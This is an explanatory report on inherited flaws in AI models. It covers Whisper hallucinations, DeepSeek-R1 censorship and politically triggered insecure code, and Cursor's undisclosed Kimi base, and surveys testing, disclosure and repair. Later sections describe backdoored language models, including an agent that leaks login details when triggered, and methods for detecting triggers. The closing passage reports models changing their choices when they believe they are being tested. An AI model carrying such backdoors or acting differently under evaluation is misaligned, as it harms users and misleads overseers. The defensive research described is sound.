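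The easiest way to test for the flaw is to play the model a recording with no speech in it, since any text it produces is then an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) ran this test and found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. The text was typically a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase that sounds like a subtitle. The paper also lists the phrases Whisper most often invents, which a downstream developer can use as a filter. Such a filter is easy to build and needs no access to the weights, but it can't catch an invented sentence that looks like something a patient might say.

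Outside researchers have since produced more thorough repairs. *Calm-Whisper* reduced invented text on non-speech audio by over 80% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, looked for signs of the problem in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, few of which are active at any time. A small group of these features carried much of the information about whether Whisper would invent text.

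They then adjusted these features while the model was running. This cut the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper large-v3 produced made-up text from 86.88% to 27.33%. For the smaller version of Whisper they tested, the rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11%. Errors on real speech rose slightly. The large model's starting rate is more than twice the 40.3% in the earlier work, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips and settings. Neither figure applies to ordinary recordings, which are mostly speech.

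Even after the adjustment, large-v3 invented text for more than a quarter of the silent or noisy clips. As of June 2026, these researchers were still working on a model that OpenAI released in 2023.

### DeepSeek-R1: censorship

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Journalists who tried DeepSeek's chatbot that month found that it avoided questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. This behaviour could have come from a separate filter on DeepSeek's servers that checked the chatbot's answers. The downloadable model would not include such a filter, so the finding did not prove that downstream developers would inherit the behaviour.

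CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives direct evidence that at least some of the censorship is in the weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's app or API. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning, which users of the open model can read, sometimes described the group as sensitive and planned the whole task in detail before the model gave a one-line refusal.

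A downstream developer, the American AI search company Perplexity, fixed this by fine-tuning R1 to answer the questions it had been avoiding. It published the result, R1 1776, with open weights. According to eWeek, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that might be censored, then collected prompts on them and trained the model to answer openly. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and gave no forecast. The retrained model discussed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American firms.

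Perplexity checked the repair with a multilingual set of more than 1,000 examples. According to the *R1 1776* model card, human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. This is a reasonable test, but Perplexity also chose the topics, so a censored subject that its experts overlooked would probably be missing from both the training data and the test.

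In an outside check, Rager and colleagues (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025) searched automatically for subjects that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 would not discuss. The model generally did not refuse. But after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it again refused in ways that matched the Chinese government's line. Many firms quantize models to save money, so a developer could download a repaired model and partly undo the repair without meaning to.

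Perplexity paid for the work, presumably because it wanted to use R1 in its own products. Firms that had already built on the original R1 would have to switch to R1 1776 and repeat their fine-tuning, or do work similar to Perplexity's.

### DeepSeek-R1: insecure code

CrowdStrike's main finding was about the security of the code R1 writes. Its researchers used 50 coding tasks and added short descriptions of who or what the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. These details were irrelevant to the task, so they should not have affected the code. The method resembles the paired-CV tests of hiring tools.

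The researchers combined the tasks with 121 descriptions and ran each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer for security. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the scoring model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2% when it mentioned the industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is roughly right in relative terms, but the absolute rise is about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code. These are averages, so code written from a prompt with a trigger may still be sound.

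In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but its administration page was open to anyone, which exposed users' personal data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe weaknesses every time. When they asked for a football fan club's site, the flaws were much milder. This comparison is less controlled than the 50 tasks because the two websites differed in more than the name of the group.

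CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. It had much the same bias, often in a more extreme form. This is the most direct evidence of inheritance in any of these cases, because the same test gave similar results for both models. However, there is no identified result for that Llama model before DeepSeek trained it. CrowdStrike did compare R1 with a 70-billion-parameter Western model, but did not name it.

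CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the bias exists, though DeepSeek has training records that might be enough to do so. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then affect unrelated tasks such as coding.

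CrowdStrike published the finding and advised companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they plan to use them. It reported no repair and no test of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of the model. The retraining might have weakened the association behind the insecure code, or it might have changed only what the model says about politics. Until someone repairs the model, whoever runs it has to find the insecure code, and the risk falls on users of badly built websites, who could well be the Uyghurs or Tibetans whose mention triggered the flaw.

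### Cursor and its undisclosed base model

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. It did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program on his or her own computer and found a request in which the model's name included "kimi-k2p5".

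The previous version of Composer had blocked this sort of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. A Cursor executive confirmed the same day that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Cursor promised to name the base model next time. Moonshot supported Cursor's account and said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence at launch.

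Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. According to the report, Cursor chose it for its coding knowledge, its ability to track a program's state, its efficiency, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The company said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computation and its own training for the rest.

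That is far more extra training than the recruitment firm would do, and it may well have changed many of Kimi's behaviors. But the share of computation doesn't measure which ones remain. No one has shown that Composer 2 inherited a particular defect from Kimi.

A customer who wants to look for an inherited flaw still needs to know the base model. CrowdStrike had warned that other models might have biases like R1's, and listed an earlier Kimi model among the Chinese releases since R1. A security team that knew Composer 2 came from Kimi could have run CrowdStrike's test on it. Otherwise, the team would have had little reason to think of Tibet or Falun Gong when testing a coding tool.

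*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch, so the company may eventually avoid inheriting flaws from a base model. Few downstream developers could afford to train from scratch.

### The US House report on Chinese open-weight models

The Cursor episode helped prompt a congressional inquiry. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models, and in July they extended the inquiry to DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), refers to claims that Moonshot had trained its models on the outputs of American ones. If those claims are true, Composer 2 may also descend from American models without the knowledge of their developers or Cursor's customers, and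 a flaw in Composer 2 might have begun in one of those models.

In their final report, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn of a repeat of the Huawei affair, in which American carriers bought cheap Chinese network equipment and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

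Citing the companies' answers, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into use at a cost of at least $5,000 each.

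Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so they had no supplier under contract to warn them of a flaw or fix it. An outsider could also learn little from their spending about which models they used. DoorDash could switch models almost at once for most uses, but replacing one that it had embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but it has no effect on flaws the models have learned.

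Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees' concern about learned flaws draws on research into insecure code generated after politically sensitive prompts. They also cite an estimate that cutting the refusal rate of a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% would cost $4,400. Because this would involve deliberately removing safeguards, the estimate is better evidence of what open weights permit than of what a careful downstream developer would inherit.

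The published details show which base models Airbnb and DoorDash use, but not that any flaw reached their customers. The chairmen's case is about national security and dependence on China, and evidence of inherited defects is a small part of it. Testing Airbnb's assistant against the original Qwen model would provide better evidence of whether it inherited any flaws.

The report makes 12 recommendations. They include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). With either, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi without anyone intercepting network traffic. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would not help a company that inherits a flaw from an American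 model, as Nabla may have done.

### Who finds the flaws

In every case, the public learned of the problem from someone outside the chain. University researchers found the images in LAION-5B and measured Whisper's hallucinations. Journalists noticed DeepSeek's censorship, a security company found the insecure code, and a developer identified Cursor's base model. The committees got their information by asking the companies for documents, which most outsiders can't do.

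Outsiders are probably the first to find a flaw less often than these cases suggest. When a company finds an inherited flaw in testing and fixes it without announcing it, the flaw doesn't appear in the news. LAION had filtered out some illegal material before the Stanford researchers examined its dataset, and Nabla already knew that Whisper's transcripts could include made-up text when the Associated Press contacted the company. Outsiders are more likely to publish what they find, because researchers are rewarded for publishing and security companies can win customers by doing so.

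The outsiders also depended on access that others had given them, often without intending it to be used this way. LAION's dataset was public, and anyone could download Whisper and R1. Fynn relied on a model name that Cursor had forgotten to hide. If they had rented a model from a provider that disclosed neither the weights nor the training data, the same people could have tested its outputs but would have struggled to show where a flaw came from.

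Different kinds of groups made the repairs. LAION fixed its own dataset with outside help, Perplexity retrained another company's model, and academics published corrections for Whisper. None of these repairs changed the copies of the dataset or models already in use.

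## How can a downstream developer find a flaw, and how does a repair reach it?

The recruitment firm can find an inherited flaw by testing, or hear about it from somebody else. Either way, the firm needs a repair that works on the copy of the model in its product.

### Testing the base model and the product

The firm should start testing by recording which base model it downloaded, the exact version, the file hash and any earlier models that the base model was built from. These records let it look up flaws that other people have reported. It should also keep an untouched copy of the base model for comparison. A firm that rents its model can't keep a copy, but it can note the version and save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts before the provider replaces the model.

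Next, the firm tests the base model before fine-tuning it. It first writes the test cases, such as pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, and fixes the prompt, settings and scoring rule. If the base model has not yet learned to follow instructions, the firm can compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. After fine-tuning, the firm runs the same cases in the same way.

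| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Flaw | The product inherited it, though the firm's data may add to it | A different base model, or better-balanced data |
| No flaw | Flaw | Fine-tuning introduced it, or brought out a hidden tendency of the base model | The same data on a different base model |
| Flaw | No flaw | Fine-tuning removed it, or it no longer shows on these cases | New cases with different wording |
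| No flaw | No flaw | The flaw is absent, or too rare for the test to detect | More cases, and monitoring in use |

Fine-tuning a second base model on the same job applications can settle some of the doubtful cases. If both fine-tuned models score the same group lower by the same amount, the applications are the more likely cause. Itzhak and colleagues' dataset swap relies on the same reasoning. The firm should also repeat each run with several random seeds. This is expensive for a small firm, but it costs less than blaming the wrong supplier.

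The firm then compares the results by group and by condition, because an average can hide a serious fault. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's insecure code only because it varied who the code was for. A firm testing a hiring tool needs separate results for gender, race, age, disability and language, and for conditions such as short CVs or assertively worded job adverts.

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the tool passes about half of all applicants and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. The firm needs nearly 10,000 CVs per group if the CVs are unrelated. Paired CVs usually need far fewer, because most of the variation between applicants cancels out.

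The firm should also test the finished product, which contains more than the model. Neumann and Singh describe an imaginary workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model responds accordingly. The employee ends up with a formal report on file for ordinary stress. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the error, since the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

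After release, the firm has to monitor the tool. The employer knows who reached the shortlist, so the contract should require it to share shortlist figures by group where the law allows. Somebody also has to keep the inputs long enough to investigate complaints. Nabla's customers could not do such an investigation once the audio was gone. The firm should rerun its fixed test set whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes.

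### How many tests are enough?

If a model fails on a fraction p of its outputs, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in a fraction p of outputs, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For a fault in 1 of 1,000 outputs, 300 tests have a 26% chance of revealing it, and 1,000 tests have a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests, the point at which (0.999)^n falls to 0.05.

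By the same formula, if n tests produce no failures, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A tool that passes 300 tests could therefore still fail on 1 in 100 outputs, which would mean mishandling about 2,000 of every 200,000 CVs.

These numbers hold only if the test cases resemble real use, the tester recognises a failure, and each test uses a different case. If one CV in 1,000 always causes the fault and the others never do, a tester who runs ten CVs 300 times each will get 3,000 outputs but almost certainly miss the fault.

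*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences between prompts by giving each one its own failure probability, pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure across n prompts is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few prompts with high probabilities often account for most of the risk. A prompt that passes once might still fail in a hundred runs, so its failure probability is more informative than a single pass.

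Their method estimates these probabilities on a small test set and forecasts the largest probability in a much bigger set. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the forecast.

In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is too coarse to distinguish a fault in 1 of 1,000 outputs from one in 1 of 5,000, but it is better than treating a clean test as proof of safety. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten chosen prompts, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set, which is not true if an attacker has planted a trigger.

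### Finding behaviour that needs a trigger

A backdoored model may have a failure rate near 100% when the trigger is present and near zero otherwise. For random tests, p is therefore roughly the chance that a test case contains the trigger. If one ordinary CV in a million contains it, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of setting off the backdoor, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three million tests. An attacker can also pick a phrase that never occurs in ordinary CVs, in which case testing with ordinary CVs will never set off the backdoor.

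Several methods from 2025 and 2026 examine the model itself instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no training data or knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and when prompted with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, they can reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks phrases by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, which makes the search easier.

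The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The clean sample is small. By the formula above, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the recruitment firm's 70-billion-parameter model is outside that range. The scanner also has more trouble with triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and would probably struggle to detect biased scoring of CVs for the same reason.

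*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of about 800 backdoored models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found generic phrases that defeated the model's safeguards whether or not it had a backdoor.

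A simpler search worked wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. But they had added the planted trigger to the list, so the result shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding an unknown phrase of several words. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, although a model whose safeguards fail unusually easily deserves suspicion.

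Comparing the suspect model with another can narrow the search. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took a public model they assumed to be clean and trained it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but has no examples of the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts related to the trigger, even if none contains the trigger itself.

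They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the relevant groups near the top. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the ranking scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, a released model they tested for political censorship. The better of two ways of measuring the difference scored 0.54 there, against 0.16 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but a firm that tested only with CVs might have none.

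Other tools detect the behaviour as it happens. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On a test model from 2024, it scored inputs containing the trigger higher than ordinary ones over 99% of the time. The classifier would have to run continuously, and only a party with access to the model's internals can run it.

Some methods can find a flaw without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

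False alarms are another problem. *TokenScanner* (2026) detected 96.55% of backdoored adapters for image generators but wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If one adapter in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in twelve flagged adapters would have one. A hub could use such a scanner to choose adapters for closer inspection, but should not delete everything it flags.

All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activity, but most don't need the original training data. A customer who only rents access to the model can test suspected triggers, compare its answers with another model's, and monitor what the system does. That may be enough when someone has already published a likely trigger, as CrowdStrike did with political terms. Otherwise, the customer mostly has to rely on the provider.

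### Whether a warning reaches the people using a model

People using a model may not hear about a flaw even after it is published. The best evidence concerns flaws in model files, which are easier to detect than learned flaws. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026.

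Developers' code still referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1%. The search found 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories (project folders). It also found 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face that used flagged models, and 185 software packages from repositories that mentioned them.

Some of these references are harmless. The model with the most references, 976, is a test model that developers mainly use to check their software automatically. A reference also doesn't prove that a program loads the model, and some developers may have written theirs before the warning appeared. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

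Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 further models, which had 22,963 downloads in total. The database had flagged only 43 of those 419. The other 376 aren't necessarily safe, since a scanner may not have checked them.

A repair can fail to spread to fine-tuned models. One model that classifies the sentiment of a text had over 655,000 downloads and used a file format that can carry executable code. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to a format that stores only numbers, even though converting a file is far easier than removing a learned bias.

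Nguyen and colleagues also examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how programs use flagged models. They grouped the recurring code patterns into four types. Some programs pass the model's name straight to a loading function, while others first store the name in a variable, send it through a function of their own, or load the model only under some condition. These conditions concerned practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the computer. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its file matched a published hash.

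The researchers then examined 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose the program to the reported flaw. In 553, the safeguard was missing or switched off. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code. This makes the exposure plausible, though the researchers did not run the programs to test whether an attack would succeed.

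These are mostly flaws in files and architecture. The models in the closer analysis had 237 flaws related to unsafe file formats, 59 related to unsafe operations while running, and no backdoors. The scanner does not cover poisoned training data or bias in hiring, so the 22.1% does not estimate how many developers use models with learned flaws. But if warnings fail to reach developers when a scanner can identify the faulty file, they are probably no more likely to reach them when the flaw is a disputed pattern in a model's scores.

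Ordinary software has better warning systems. Tools such as Dependabot compare a project's list of components with published warnings and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend something similar for models, including a warning when a program tries to download a flagged one. They also propose machine-readable records that pass warnings on to derived models, which would help the recruitment firm even if it had never heard of the original report.

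### Reporting a flaw to several suppliers

Whoever finds a flaw in one model may need to tell many companies. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that many flaws are "transferable", meaning that they also occur in models with similar training data or architectures. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Such a center could pass one report to all the affected developers and record who had responded.

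The proposal came out of a 2024 workshop whose participants also wanted standard report forms and more disclosure programmes at AI companies. The idea comes from software security, where a researcher can report a weakness privately to a coordinator, suppliers get time to prepare a fix, and the public then learns about the weakness and the fix.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Eight had some coordination between organisations, but the survey found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The forms also asked for different things, with 53 fields in one and seven in another. Most recorded only the model's name, but to reproduce a problem, a developer usually also needs to know the model's version and how the person was using it.

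The team built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, that requires six items of information and accepts up to about 30. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and it suggests recipients. The reporter can choose several, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. The tool launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations at first.

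The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long coordinated warnings about software. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff can check whether other suppliers share a flaw and arrange disclosure with those that do. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security weakness. Companies' security teams already monitor these numbers.

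This still may not reach the recruitment firm. FLARE-AI directs a report to the developer of the model named in it, but nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded that model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning. For now, the firm would have to know which models its own was built from and search for reports about them. A CVE number would make the search easier, but a bias against Tamil speakers might not count as a security weakness and so might never get one.

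Company disclosure programmes are also uneven. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes an Anthropic programme for cyber-related jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It allows researchers to report a jailbreak to other affected companies and to publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

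The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a House bill introduced on 18 June, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting programme. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Representative Deborah Ross, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose weaknesses in their own models. Because reporting would be voluntary, the programme would be most useful for flaws that developers are already willing to admit.

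### Getting a repair into the product

Repairing a hosted model can break products that customers built around the old behaviour. If a corrected model gives slightly lower scores to all CVs, a recruitment tool with a fixed pass mark will reject more people, even if the correction made the scores fairer. The provider can reduce the damage by announcing changes and offering both versions for a while, so customers can test the new one before switching.

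Downloaded weights change only if the firm changes them, so it has to adopt a corrected base model itself.

The most direct way for a firm to get the repair is to fine-tune again on the corrected base. The firm needs its original fine-tuning data, the settings it used and enough computing power, so it should keep the data and settings from the start. It also has to test the result in full, because the new base may have flaws that the old one did not, and fine-tuning could bring the old flaw back if the firm's own data reinforces it.

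A cheaper method transfers the changes from the earlier fine-tuning. Every weight in the fine-tuned model differs from the same weight in the old base by some amount. The firm calculates these differences and adds them to the corrected base:

new product = corrected base + (old product − old base)

Lin and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with two versions of Meta's Llama model. They took the changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose by 10.7 percentage points without any further training. The resulting model beat Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It was also a better starting point for more fine-tuning.

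This shows that useful abilities can move to a new base, but not that a repair survives the move. The formula can be rearranged as old product + (corrected base − old base), so the firm is in effect adding the upstream developer's correction to its existing product. An upstream developer could therefore publish the correction as a file of differences for others to add. But the firm's own changes could interact with the correction and weaken it. The subtraction also requires the weights of the old and corrected bases to correspond. They may not correspond if the developer retrained the base from scratch, for example to remove poisoned data, even if the architecture is the same.

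*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) offers another way to move fine-tuning to a new release without retraining or extra data. It also warns that rapid updates can introduce biases and errors, so developers need to keep checking the updated models. Nobody in either project measured whether an inherited bias or backdoor was gone after the transfer. That experiment would be fairly easy to run and very useful to firms like this one.

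If no corrected base exists, the firm can put a filter around the model. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that such filters need neither the weights nor the training data, so they also work with rented models. Its example is an AI agent with a backdoor that leaks login details only when the system date is in 2026. A filter that inspects each action can block the leak without identifying the date trigger.

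Filters work best when a single output is visibly wrong, like the phrases that Whisper often invents. But a filter that checks one CV's score of 6 out of 10 cannot detect that the model would have given the same CV a 7 if it hadn't listed Tamil. The firm could remove languages from CVs before scoring them, but it would lose information that matters for some jobs, and other details might still reveal that an applicant speaks Tamil.

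Withdrawing a flawed model or tool is the last resort. When an upstream developer takes a model off a hub, existing copies stay in use, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The recruitment firm has more control if it runs its tool on its own servers, because it can switch the tool off for every employer at once. It should agree with employers beforehand on a fallback, such as human review of all applications. They might need the fallback for months, judging by DoorDash's estimate for replacing embedded models.

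After any repair, the firm has to repeat its tests, and confirming a repair can take more tests than finding the flaw did. Suppose a flaw affected 1 in 1,000 outputs and the upstream developer says it now affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. The firm would need about 30,000 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that this is true of its own product.

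## What do model cards tell a downstream developer?

The recruitment firm would probably read the base model's card before testing anything, because the card can be read in minutes, while testing takes weeks. The firm would learn from a good card which flaws to look for first. How much it learns depends on what the upstream developer measured and chose to publish.

### What the original proposal asked for

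*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. At the time, systematic errors often came to light only when the people they affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

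The proposed card has nine sections. The first gives basic facts, including the developer, version, licence and an address for questions. The others cover intended uses, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card's test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. They explain why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over its treatment of Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Similarly, a hiring tool could pass separate tests for race and gender and still reject Black women.

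"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which describes a system that scores how toxic a comment is. The card compares version 1, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with version 5, which performed more evenly across identity groups. A company still using version 1 could learn from this card what was wrong with its copy and that a better version existed.

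The proposal is weaker on inheritance. The template has no field for a base model, although the other sample card describes a fine-tuned model, a smile detector that its developers first trained to recognise faces. The card names the photographs they used for fine-tuning and testing, but not the data they used for the face recognition training. Developers may also withhold details of proprietary training data, though they should give at least the mix of groups in it.

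Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading claims, and they also recommended outside audits.

### Three documents from 2026

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the recruitment firm's model. Moonshot's model card, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, gives results on 45 benchmarks covering reasoning, coding, office work and vision. The footnotes detail which software ran each test and at what settings. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model treats groups of people differently, and the card has no section on limitations. A careful firm would also read the longer technical report that the card links to.

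NVIDIA (2026) hosts Kimi K3 and publishes its own card for it. NVIDIA entered "Undisclosed" in the fields for the size of the training data and for how Moonshot collected and labelled it. The ten benchmark results are Moonshot's own. The card also includes a warning that the model will not blur people in the images it generates, but Kimi K3 produces only text, so the warning presumably came from a template.

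| What the firm would want to know | Moonshot's card | NVIDIA's card |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model score some groups lower? | No results | No results, but advice to test with data from the intended use |
| What did Moonshot train it on? | No information | "Undisclosed" |
| Does it slant answers or write worse code on political subjects? | No results | No results |
| Did Moonshot derive it from an earlier model? | A comparison with Kimi K2's efficiency, but no named parent | Kimi K3 itself listed as the base |
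| Where can a user report a problem? | A support email address | A reporting link |

One useful detail in Moonshot's card is that the company trained Kimi K3 to work with weights stored at low precision, starting from supervised fine-tuning. Censorship returned to Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 when its weights were stored at lower precision, so a firm that fine-tunes Kimi K3 should test the low-precision version it plans to sell.

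For a closed model, the firm could read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic tested the model for bias and reports mixed results for its safeguards, which is more than either Kimi card provides. The firm would still need to run its own tests on CVs. Even tests that used CVs produced different results for Llama-3.3-70B, so a general bias test is a weak guide to how a model will rank applicants.

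The firm would also have to keep checking for a new card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. A customer that moved to the new version could no longer rely on the results in the 5.1 card.

Results in a card may also fail to predict behaviour in use if the model can recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

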